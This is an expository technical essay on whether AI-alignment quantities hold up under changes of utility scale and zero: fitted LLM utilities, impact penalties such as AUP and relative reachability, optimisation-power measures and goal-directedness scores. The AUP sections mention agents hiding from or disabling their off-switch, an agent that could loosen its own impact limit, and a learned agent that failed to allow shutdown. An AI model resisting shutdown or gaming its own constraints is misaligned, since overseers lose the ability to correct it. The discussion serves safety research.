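| Average error in the utilities of lotteries | Changes with the unit | A shared rule for the unit |
| Standard deviation between models' utilities for the same outcome | Changes with both | A shared rule for both |

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of numbers. Suppose one model's utilities for three outcomes are 1, 0 and −1, and another's are −1, 0 and 1. Their preferences are opposite, and the cosine similarity is −1. Adding 3 to every utility leaves both models' preferences unchanged but raises the similarity to 0.86. If each model's utilities are first shifted to have an average of zero, cosine similarity equals the correlation, which adding a constant doesn't change.

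If two models' utilities are scaled to have the same mean and variance, the average squared difference between them depends only on their correlation. A fall in the standard deviation across models is then the same finding as a rise in correlation, so it is not separate evidence. Economists normalise people's utilities in the same way. This scaling lets us say that two models rank and space outcomes alike, but not that one cares more about an outcome than the other does.

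### Later tests of the fitted utilities

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) refitted utilities for Qwen3-30B while varying its deployment context. The broad ordering of outcomes stayed much the same, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47 when the model reasoned before answering and 1.36 when it did not. Because exchange rates do not depend on the utility scale, these shifts reflect changes in the model's choices. A shift of 2.47 would turn a rate of 10 into about 4 or 25. The direction of such a preference may therefore be stable across contexts, while the measured rate applies only to the context in which it was measured.

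Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the utilities predict anything besides more choices of the same kind. They fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven newer models, and the fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the text won a competition. The outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's ranking. This design uses only the order of the utilities, so it does not require a unit of utility.

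A panel of other language models, which did not know the promised outcome, preferred the text written for the high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Urging the model to do well raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the judges could detect extra effort. The models may not have believed that a sponsor existed, and a preference could affect behavior other than writing quality. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time in open-ended questions, but those questions also asked for a choice.

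*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) measures utility in US dollars, which fixes the unit. Language models answer questions about a described person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotel rooms, some with prices attached. If raising a flight's price by $50 lowers the value of the offer by exactly $50, answers to different kinds of question should all fit one set of dollar values, but the models' answers did not. Because the unit is known, a researcher can detect errors in the size of a preference that a Thurstonian fit with a free scale would absorb. Even consistent answers could be wrong about the person, and the test would not detect this.

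## Side-effect penalties put through the check

A reward function rarely covers everything its designer cares about. In an example from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a robot has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands in the shortest path. A robot with no reason to care about vases will break it. Designers can't list every possible accident, so researchers have looked for a general measure of how much an agent disturbs its surroundings, called an impact measure. The agent then maximises

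reward − λ · impact.

The coefficient λ is an exchange rate, like the KL coefficient, and its unit is reward per unit of impact. (Krakovna and colleagues write it as β.)

The same robot might have to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Suppose breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each have an impact of 0.2, the shortcut through the vase adds 1 to the reward, and the omelette adds 50. With λ = 20, the penalty for each breakage is 4, so the robot walks around the vase but makes the omelette, as it should. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten and leaves λ at 20, the shortcut adds 10 and the penalty is still 4, so the robot breaks the vase.

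### Impact as a change in what the agent could achieve

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Alexander Turner developed, measures impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, represent these goals by a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest expected return the agent could get from auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

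PENALTY(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

where "nothing" is the action of doing nothing for one step.

Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases. An agent that stays able to achieve many goals will often preserve the one its designers should have given it, even if that goal is not one of them. The penalty also counts increases in ability. Otherwise, an agent about to be switched off could hide without penalty, because hiding would only increase its ability to achieve those goals.

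Subtraction removes the arbitrary zero of each auxiliary reward but leaves its arbitrary unit. Adding up the differences therefore raises the same problem as adding Ann's utility to Bob's. A designer has to decide how much weight each auxiliary reward gets relative to the others, and then how much weight their total gets relative to the main reward.

### One paperclip as the unit

Turner's first version, from 2018, used every utility function that a computer program can calculate, with values between 0 and 1. It gave more weight to functions with shorter programs. The shared range limits how much any one function can count, but the weights depend on which programming language the programs are written in.

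To set the exchange rate, Turner imagined a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip when the agent sends a signal. The agent calculates the penalty for sending the signal, and this becomes the unit of impact. The score of a plan is

utility − (total penalty) / (N × penalty for one paperclip),

where the designer chooses the whole number N. The agent's own utility also lies between 0 and 1, so a plan with more than N paperclips' worth of impact always scores worse than doing nothing.

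If all the auxiliary utilities ran from 0 to 100, both penalties would be 100 times as large and the score would stay the same. Rescaling only the agent's own utility to run from 0 to 100 would change the score, which would let the agent accept up to 100N paperclips' worth of impact.

In one of Turner's examples, painting part of a floor has a utility of 1 and a penalty of 0.25. With N = 1 and a unit of 0.5, painting scores 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the agent paints. With a unit of 0.2, painting would score −0.25, and the agent would do nothing. An agent could therefore loosen its own limit by making the paperclip device more disruptive, which would increase the unit. To prevent this, Turner gave a penalty of 1.01, more than any utility can offset, to every action the agent expects to increase the unit.

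A commenter objected that this might rule out half of all actions, presumably because almost any action shifts the estimate slightly up or down. Turner called this a great point.

As a further safeguard, the agent could calculate the penalties for 50 small acts similar to making a paperclip and use the smallest penalty above zero, from this or any earlier step, as the unit. The unit would then be at most the impact of making a paperclip. The commenter replied that a smaller unit makes the agent more likely to do nothing, and that a fixed penalty of 1.01 for every action would meet nearly all of Turner's criteria for a good impact measure. Turner had concentrated on ruling out bad outcomes and thought relaxing the rule later would not be too hard.

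The unit can also be zero, for example if the agent is so powerful that it can undo anything. The formula would then divide by zero, so Turner again applied the penalty of 1.01 to every action except doing nothing.

The commenter also doubted that a paperclip is a fair reference. People may accept the device as harmless, while almost any other action makes them slightly more likely to switch off the agent. Being switched off prevents the agent from pursuing any goal, so even a small change in the probability of shutdown could incur a penalty worth many paperclips. Turner acknowledged that this might make the agent too cautious.

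The penalty also depends on the length of a step. Suppose one action raises the attainable value of a goal by 1. If the designer splits it into two shorter actions, the first might raise the value by 3 and the second lower it by 2, for a total penalty of 5 instead of 1. Splitting actions can never reduce the total, and the paperclip remains a single action. Turner later worked on a reformulation to remove this effect.

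### A scale taken from the auxiliary values

The 2019 version uses a finite set of auxiliary rewards and the objective

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where R is the main reward. Turner and colleagues suggest two choices for SCALE. One is the penalty for some mild action, much like the paperclip. The other, which they used in their experiments, is the sum of the auxiliary Q-values for doing nothing, and it requires all auxiliary rewards to be positive.

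To test the second choice, suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, each with a Q-value of 10 if the agent does nothing. Action X lowers the first Q-value by 4 and the second by 1. Action Y lowers the first by 1 and the second by 5.

| Change to the auxiliary rewards | SCALE | Scaled penalty for X | Scaled penalty for Y | Smaller penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | X |
| Both multiplied by 10 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.30 | X |
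| A constant that raises every Q-value by 40 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.06 | X |
| Only the first multiplied by 10 | 110 | 0.37 | 0.14 | Y |

Multiplying every auxiliary reward by the same positive factor leaves the scaled penalty unchanged, but adding the same constant to each reward does not. In a task that never ends, with the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, adding 0.16 to every auxiliary reward raises every Q-value by 40. The scaled penalties fall to a fifth, and λ would have to be five times as large to compensate. Turner and colleagues prove that the objective stays the same under either change if SCALE is a penalty, because the constant then cancels in the divisor too.

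The proof covers only changes that apply to all the auxiliary rewards alike. Multiplying one of them by ten doesn't change the preferences it represents, but the agent now prefers Y to X if both earn the same main reward. Neither choice of SCALE can prevent this, because dividing the penalties for X and Y by the same number doesn't change which is smaller. A designer could instead divide each auxiliary reward's change by its own change under the mild action, but this fails when the change under the mild action is zero.

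In the experiments, Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random, all between 0 and 1, so none had a much larger unit than the others. They also suggest using goals from an agent's earlier training, such as handling vases, cleaning and making widgets. A designer who used those goals would first have to put their rewards on a common scale.

For the main reward, they prove that multiplying R by c requires multiplying λ by c to keep the agent's behavior the same. In most of their small grid environments, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. No auxiliary reward is available afterwards, so the penalty equals SCALE and the agent gets 1 − λ. That is 0.33 with their default of λ = 0.67, and with λ above 1 the agent never goes to the goal. If the goal were worth 100 and λ stayed at 0.67, the agent would behave as if λ were 0.0067. In a grid where the agent could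 irreversibly push a crate into a corner, it did so again when λ was low.

Their result also allows the designer to add a constant to the main reward, but that is not safe in these grids, where reaching the goal ends the episode.

An AUP agent that planned ahead with a perfect model achieved the best outcome in all five grids. A version that learned without a model failed in one, where it should have let itself be switched off. This version compared each action with doing nothing for a single step. For an auxiliary goal of staying switched on, disabling the switch immediately has a value of 250, and waiting has a value of 249 because the agent can still disable it at the next step. The penalty is only 1, but it would be 250 if the agent compared disabling the switch with being switched off. The size of an impact, and so the right λ, depends on how long the agent waits before making the comparison.

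### A coefficient found by search

Krakovna and colleagues base their penalty on the states that an agent can still reach. The reachability of a state is γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor and N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there. If the agent cannot get there, the reachability is 0. Their measure, relative reachability, averages the agent's loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline such as having done nothing.

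This impact measure is a pure number between 0 and 1, so there are no auxiliary units to match, but it depends on how the designer divides the world into states. If an action makes 2 out of 10 states unreachable, its impact is 0.2. If the designer splits each of those two states into ten more detailed ones, the same action makes 20 out of 28 states unreachable, and its impact is 0.71. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that future versions could weight states by how much people value being able to reach them.

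The coefficient λ still has the unit of reward. Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent 50 for completing its task and tried eight values of λ, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty in each environment. They kept the value that performed best on a function, hidden from the agent, that represents the designer's true preferences. When Turner and colleagues tested relative reachability, they used λ = 0.2 with a reward of 1, which is equivalent to λ = 10 with a reward of 50.

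This kind of search is good for comparing impact measures, because a measure that fails even at its best λ must have a fault other than a badly chosen λ. One older measure depends only on how easily the agent can return to the baseline state. It failed in a grid where the agent has to push a box out of its way and should avoid pushing it into a corner. Both moves are irreversible, so both got the maximum penalty, and no λ could separate them. But the search does not help a designer set λ in practice, because a designer who could already score every outcome by the true preferences could put that score in the reward and would not need a side-effect penalty.

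### Why marginal rates decide

Turner, under the username TurnTrout, returned to the choice of coefficient in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020). The objective there is utility − impact/R, so R is 1/λ and has the unit of impact per utility. A larger R makes the agent more daring.

The post illustrates this with a person choosing between jobs, where utility is money and impact is time. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, delivering newspapers pays $45 for four hours, and tending a garden pays $15 for one hour. R then has units of hours per dollar, and 1/R is the value of an hour.

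| Value of an hour | R (hours per dollar) | Lawn | Newspapers | Garden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 0.04 | −$5 | −$55 | −$10 | Nothing |
| $11.25 | 0.089 | $8.75 | $0 | $3.75 | Lawn |
| $8.33 | 0.12 | $11.67 | $11.67 | $6.67 | Lawn or newspapers |
| $5 | 0.20 | $15 | $25 | $10 | Newspapers |

The newspapers pay $11.25 an hour on average, but someone who values an hour at $11.25 should mow the lawn. Compared with mowing, the newspapers bring in an extra $25 for an extra three hours, or $8.33 an hour, so switching to them is worthwhile only when R exceeds 3/25 hours per dollar.

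In general, a plan with more utility and more impact than another scores higher when R is greater than the difference in impact divided by the difference in utility. The zero of utility cancels in that difference, but R is in units of impact per unit of utility, so its value has to change when either unit does. Someone who switches from hours to minutes has to change R from 3/25 hours per dollar to 7.2 minutes per dollar. If R stayed at 0.12, mowing the lawn would score 20 − 60/0.12 = −480, and the person would turn down every job.

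A designer could instead set a hard limit on impact and let the agent maximise utility within it. The limit is measured in units of impact, so it doesn't require a unit of utility. But a person with a limit of four hours would deliver newspapers for less than $20 an hour even if they valued each hour at $20, because nothing is subtracted for hours within the limit.

### The gap before a catastrophe

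A designer who doesn't know the right R can start with a small value and raise it until the agent does something useful. But a catastrophic plan could become optimal before a useful one does. TurnTrout gives conditions that rule this out.

Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, acceptable plans have an impact of at most 1 and differ in utility by up to 0.3, and catastrophes have an impact of at least 10. The best acceptable plan has an impact of at most 1 and at least 0.3 more utility than any plan too poor to be acceptable, so an acceptable plan becomes optimal by R = 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A catastrophe gains at most 1 in utility over doing nothing, so it cannot be optimal before R = 10.

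The second threshold is three times the first. TurnTrout calls the plans α-buffered if this ratio is at least 1 + α, so here α is 2. If the worst acceptable plan has a utility of 0.4, a catastrophe has at least 9 more impact than an acceptable plan and at most 0.6 more utility. This raises the second threshold to 15 and the ratio to 4.5. The post gives α as 4.5 in this case, but by its own definition α is 3.5.

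The ratio does not depend on the units of impact or utility. A designer who multiplies R by less than 3 at each step cannot skip from below 3.3 to above 10. But the safety of the first step does depend on the units. In a unit of impact 100 times as large, the thresholds are 0.033 and 0.1, and a designer who starts at R = 1 has already passed both. TurnTrout therefore recommends starting at the impact of making one paperclip and raising R by that amount each time. Since R is impact per utility, this means one paperclip's worth of impact for the whole range of utility.

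A commenter argued that no reasonable penalty would stop a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so a hard limit was needed. TurnTrout replied that utility lies between 0 and 1. The guarantee depends on this bound, because without it a catastrophe could become optimal at any R. It also depends on the impact measure scoring catastrophes much higher than acceptable plans, and TurnTrout admits that the argument for this will remain informal.

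*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) sets λ from observed outcomes. After each action, the method adds η × (observed loss − target loss) to λ, where loss measures harm from 0 to 1. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over n actions exceeds the target by at most ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n, where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ̄ is a value high enough to make the agent always choose a safe default. The target loss does not depend on the unit of utility, but the step size η has the same unit as λ. If λ starts at 0 and someone multiplies the agent's utilities by 100 without changing η, reaching the same guarantee can therefore take about 100 times as many actions.

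## Measures of optimisation and intelligence put through the check

An impact measure quantifies how much an agent disturbs the world. Other researchers have tried to measure how strongly an agent, or any other process, pushes the world towards a goal. They follow the example of Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which turned the vague idea of information into a quantity measured in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong post, reviews several attempts to do the same for optimisation.

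### Counting bits of optimisation

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed counting the outcomes at least as good as the one a process achieved and dividing by the number of possible outcomes. The score in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of this fraction. Reaching the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because a random pick would do at least as well a quarter of the time.

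A count of outcomes depends on how someone divides the possibilities. If they split one of the six worse outcomes into ten variants, there are 17 outcomes and the score rises to 3.1 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead uses a default distribution, which gives each outcome's probability without the optimising process. Splitting an outcome then only divides its probability among the variants. If a room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without a robot, a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits.

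The score of a single outcome uses only the order of preferences, so no change of utility scale affects it. An action with uncertain results gets the average score of its possible outcomes, and this average can rank actions differently from expected utility. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Their scores are 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits. An action that is certain to bring about the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits. An action with an even chance of the best or the worst outcome scores 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is lower, at 2 rather than 3.

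Averaging the bits treats them as a second utility function, on which the step from the middle outcome to the best is 1.7 times the step from the worst to the middle. On the agent's own utility function, the step from the middle to the best is only a third of the step from the worst to the middle.

One response is to apply the measure only to single outcomes. A commenter on the 2023 post argues that agents need utility functions to choose between gambles, whereas optimisation in general, including natural selection, is only movement up an ordering. *Order-theoretic optimization* also defines optimisation by order alone, because order theory captures many intuitive properties of optimisation in a very general form.

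For cases where the utilities are known, Yudkowsky suggested another approach, which is to measure how rarely a random plan would have an expected utility at least as high. Suppose there are four equally likely plans: each of the three outcomes for certain, and the even gamble. The certain middle outcome ranks second and scores 1 bit, and the gamble ranks third and scores 0.42 bits. This method ranks the two actions correctly and passes the invariance check, but someone has to choose the distribution over plans.

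### Attempts to use the sizes of utilities

In 2021 John Wentworth showed that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the expected length of a description. If each outcome has a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility, and a code describes an outcome of probability q in −log₂ q bits, then each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that these bits are just renamed units of utility. If an action with a certain outcome saves 1 bit compared with a gamble, multiplying all utilities by ten makes it save 10.

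One commenter suggests that the scale may have a meaning after all, because real systems probably choose noisily instead of always picking the best option. Another asks where the scale parameter would come from. The parameter is the inverse temperature β again, and the utility function alone does not determine it.

*Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (Altair, 2012) divides the rate of change of expected utility by the absolute value of expected utility. Altair wanted constant optimisation power to produce exponential growth in expected utility, because self-improving processes get increasing returns. For a single action, the equivalent is the gain in expected utility over the default, divided by the absolute value of the default expected utility. In the example, the default is 2.33, so the certain action scores 0.67/2.33 = 0.29. Adding 10 to every utility lowers the score to 0.67/12.33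 = 0.05.

Altair noticed the problem and proposed that utility has a natural zero, at the point where a process has no resources and cannot do anything. Subtracting the utility of that state from the denominator would make the formula pass the check, but this choice of reference point does not follow from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility from the worst outcome. It then takes the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and the score is minus the logarithm of that share. The score passes the check for unit and zero, but it depends on outcomes that cannot happen. Adding an impossible outcome worth −100 raises the score for the best outcome from 0.81 bits to 1.56, and as the impossible outcome gets worse the score approaches Yudkowsky's 1.58. According to the post, such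 an addition can instead make the score arbitrarily low. A simpler formula does have that fault. If the score is the logarithm of achieved utility over default utility, both measured from the worst outcome, the same addition cuts the score for the best outcome from 0.78 bits to 0.02.

Commenters on both posts suggest dividing the gain by a standard deviation, either of the default outcomes' utilities or of the expected utilities of the agent's options. The table uses the first.

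| Measure | Middle outcome for certain | Even chance of best or worst | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits | 0.58 | 0.79 | Ranks the gamble higher |
| Wentworth's bits, compared with the default | 0.67 | −0.33 | Changes with the unit |
| Altair's ratio | 0.29 | −0.14 | Changes with the zero |
| Share of utility above the worst | 0 | 0.40 | Ranks the gamble higher; depends on impossible outcomes |
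| Gain in standard deviations | 0.39 | −0.20 | Only rescales expected utility |

### Six requirements that leave little choice

A sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, published three months later, states formally what a measure should do. The measure may depend on the default distribution p, the distribution that an action produces, and the utility function u. The sequel lists six requirements:

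1. Small changes in any of these three inputs change the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying u by a positive number leaves the score the same.
3. Adding a constant to u leaves the score the same.
4. An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. If an action amounts to a lottery between two others, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by the lottery's probabilities.

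There is also an informal seventh, that the measure should be interesting and not weird. The first six almost rule this out. By requirement 6, an action's score is the average of a score f(x) for each outcome x, so f works like a utility function. By requirement 5, f ranks all lotteries as u does. Because a utility function is unique up to its unit and zero, f must equal au + b for some positive a. Requirement 4 sets b so that the default scores zero, which leaves

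score = a × (expected utility of the action − default expected utility).

Requirements 2 and 3 then mean that the constant a must shrink tenfold when utilities grow tenfold, and must not change when the zero of utility moves. So a has the unit 1/utility, and its value is the only thing left to choose.

The requirements also need an exception for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Requirement 4 gives such an agent a score of zero, and without the exception, requirements 1 and 2 would force every other score to zero. Continuity makes a scale-free model of noisy choice useless in the same way.

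Choosing *a* amounts to choosing a normalisation rule, and it is sensitive to extreme outcomes in the same way as when such rules are applied to people. For example, if we divide by the standard deviation, adding a 0.1% chance of an outcome worth −1,000 to the default lowers the certain action's score from 0.39 to 0.05.

Requirements 4 and 5 are also open to doubt. A person who wants money might earn more from a menial job than from robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. Under requirement 5, the job scores higher, though the robbery may be much harder. Whether this is a fault depends on whether optimisation power is supposed to describe how good a result is or how difficult it was to achieve.

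### The smallest change that would do as well

The sequel presents Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which keeps the first five requirements and gives up the sixth. An action's score is the size of the smallest change to the default distribution that would give at least as much expected utility as the action does. The size of a change is the KL divergence of the default from the new distribution. An agent that changes the world drastically for a small gain in expected utility therefore gets credit only for the gain. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is minus the size of the smallest change that would bring expected utility back to the default level.

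In the example, the smallest change that raises expected utility from 2.33 to 3 gives probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 to the worst, middle and best outcomes. The divergence is 0.14 bits, so the certain action scores 0.14, while the gamble scores −0.02. The calculation uses only the ranking of distributions by expected utility, so the measure passes the check for both unit and zero.

Requirement 6 fails when an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take the certain action or leave the default in place. The scores of the two options average 0.07 bits, but the coin toss as a whole scores only 0.03 bits. So no score for single outcomes can be averaged to give the score of an action. In Shannon's theory, by contrast, entropy is the average information content of individual events.

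The proposal also has an unnoticed weakness to impossible outcomes that are very good. The divergence averages over the default distribution, so it rises very little when a small probability moves to an outcome that the default rules out. If we add an impossible outcome with utility 1,000, moving less than 0.1% of the probability there raises expected utility to 3, and the certain action's score falls below 0.001 bits. Taking the divergence in the other direction would prevent this, because it would be infinite whenever an outcome that the default rules out had any probability.

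### Agents with different goals

Passing the check makes an agent's score well defined, but it doesn't make two agents' scores comparable. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two identical agents, one with an easy goal and the other with an impossible one. If their scores are the same, the measure doesn't reflect that only one succeeds. If their scores differ, the measure reflects the tasks as well as the agents. The commenter concludes that one should compare only agents with the same utility function. Someone replying accepts that other comparisons may be unfair, but sees no reason why this should rule out an invariant measure for each utility function.

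The two points are compatible. Measuring Ann's and Bob's utilities in standard deviations removes the arbitrary units but doesn't show that Ann and Bob care equally. Similarly, removing the arbitrary units from two agents' achievements doesn't show that equal scores mean equal achievements. For example, someone whose favourite outcome is an evening of television at home will score few bits on Yudkowsky's measure, however capable they are.

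### Adding up rewards across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid relying on one goal by testing an agent on every environment that a computer could simulate. Their measure is

Υ(π) = sum over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that agent π earns in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

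Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence adds rewards from different environments, which raises the same problem as adding one person's utility to another's. They require every reward to lie between 0 and 1 and the total in each environment to be at most 1. This prevents any one environment from dominating the sum, but it doesn't determine how much of the range each environment uses.

Suppose two environments have equal weight. One agent earns 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and another earns 0.4 and 0.5. The first agent has the higher total, 1.0 against 0.9. Halving all rewards in the first environment respects the bound and doesn't change how an agent should act there, but it reverses the ranking, with totals of 0.6 and 0.7. The full sum contains both versions of the environment, so the result depends on which version has the shorter program.

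The bound also lets Legg and Hutter do without a discount factor. They reject a fixed γ because every value of γ implies a time horizon, and any horizon is too short for some task. Any preference for early rewards is instead part of each environment.

The zero of the measure is a convention. With rewards between 0 and 1, even an agent that acts at random has a positive score, because some environments give rewards whatever it does. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allow rewards from −1 to 1. They prove that, for a suitable programming language, an agent that ignores rewards scores exactly zero, and changing an agent to treat rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards reverses the sign of its score. A claim that one agent is twice as intelligent as another therefore depends on the version of the measure.

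The choice of programming language matters more. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, so Legg and Hutter call K nearly independent of the language. But K appears in an exponent, so lengthening an environment's program by 20 bits divides its weight by about a million. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concludes that the measure is entirely subjective. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that requiring the language to translate easily into some reference language only moves the choice to the reference language. Alexander and Hutter see a possible advantage in this freedom of choice, since someone measuring chess ability could pick a language in which chess environments have short programs.

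*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) compares agents without putting rewards from different environments on a common scale. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, so only the order of rewards within an environment matters. With finitely many environments, Arrow's theorem would make one of them a dictator, whose vote would override all the others. That would be a poor test, because for any agent, another could earn the same reward in that environment by ignoring its observations and repeating the first agent's actions there.

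With infinitely many environments, other rules exist. Each corresponds to a free ultrafilter, which consistently specifies which sets of environments count as winning coalitions, without letting any single environment decide every comparison. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist but cannot construct one. Alexander can therefore prove general theorems about such comparisons, but nobody can use one of these rules to compare two actual agents.

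### Goal-directedness as predictability

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a goal. They take a utility function, form the Boltzmann policy for every value of β, and keep the one that best predicts the system's actions. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the average log-probability that this policy gives to the actions minus the average log-probability that a uniformly random policy gives to them.

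"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse that can go towards some cheese, with utility 1, or away from it, with utility −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β is 0.69 and its MEG is 0.19 nats. If it always goes towards the cheese, its MEG is 0.69 nats, the highest possible for one choice between two options. Doubling the utilities halves the best-fitting β and leaves both MEG scores unchanged.

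A measure with β fixed at 1 would fail the check. Doubling the utilities would raise the perfect mouse's score from 0.57 to 0.67 and lower the 80% mouse's score from 0.17 to −0.13. MacDermott and colleagues' measure passes because they fit β separately for each system and then discard it, so they never have to interpret its value.

MacDermott and colleagues' theorem shows that MEG stays the same when u is replaced by au + b for any nonzero a, including negative a. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility permits only positive a, since a negative a reverses all preferences. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time therefore has the same MEG as one that seeks it as often. They accept this because they want to know whether a result is an accident, and they mention that one could give a minus sign to systems that do worse than random.

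The invariance helps when the goal is unknown, because the unknown-goal version of MEG takes the highest score over a set of candidate utility functions. If the only thing that might matter is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are infinitely many utility functions, but the invariance reduces them to three cases: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent.

Other changes of description do affect MEG. Its maximum is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision, so it grows with the length of the task. The 80% mouse scores 1.9 nats if it faces the same choice ten times, which is more than the perfect mouse scores for choosing once. Dividing by the maximum would correct for length, but the number of options depends on how the programmer lists them. If moving towards the cheese counts as ten actions, one for each speed, and moving away counts as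 one, a random mouse goes towards the cheese 91% of the time, and the perfect mouse's MEG falls from 0.69 to 0.10 nats.

The choice of variables used to define the goal matters even more. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, given a flexible enough set of utility functions, so measuring a language model's MEG with respect to the text it writes would be uninformative. In one of their experiments, an agent crosses a windy grid beside a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area, the optimal policy's MEG for the true reward fell, because more policies could then do well by chance. Its MEG for an unknown goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those squares were the goal.

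Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue from similar cases that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, want any cheese, or just want to stop being hungry, and the score depends on which goal the researcher writes down. They also consider a maze with no cheese, where every policy is equally good. MEG is then zero, which seems right, but they reply that zero is also the highest score available, so every behaviour is as goal-directed as it could be. That reply works only if one divides the score by its maximum, which here means dividing zero by zero. The objection about describing the goal is stronger, and MacDermott and colleagues largely concede it by treating MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

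Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that measures an agent's capabilities, then compares its behaviour with the best it could do with them. This method would treat the two identical agents, one with an easy goal and one with an impossible goal, more fairly because it would not penalise an agent for failing at what it cannot do.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses simpler scores for agents that navigate grids with obstacles. One is the share of actions that are optimal, and another is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence, between the agent's policy and the optimal one. Neither changes with the unit or zero of utility, since both depend on the goal only through the optimal policy. They also don't reflect how serious a mistake is, so a wrong turn that wastes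 two steps lowers the share of optimal actions as much as one that wastes twenty. The agents chose fewer optimal actions on larger grids and on grids with more obstacles, so comparing two agents requires the same grids as well as the same goal.
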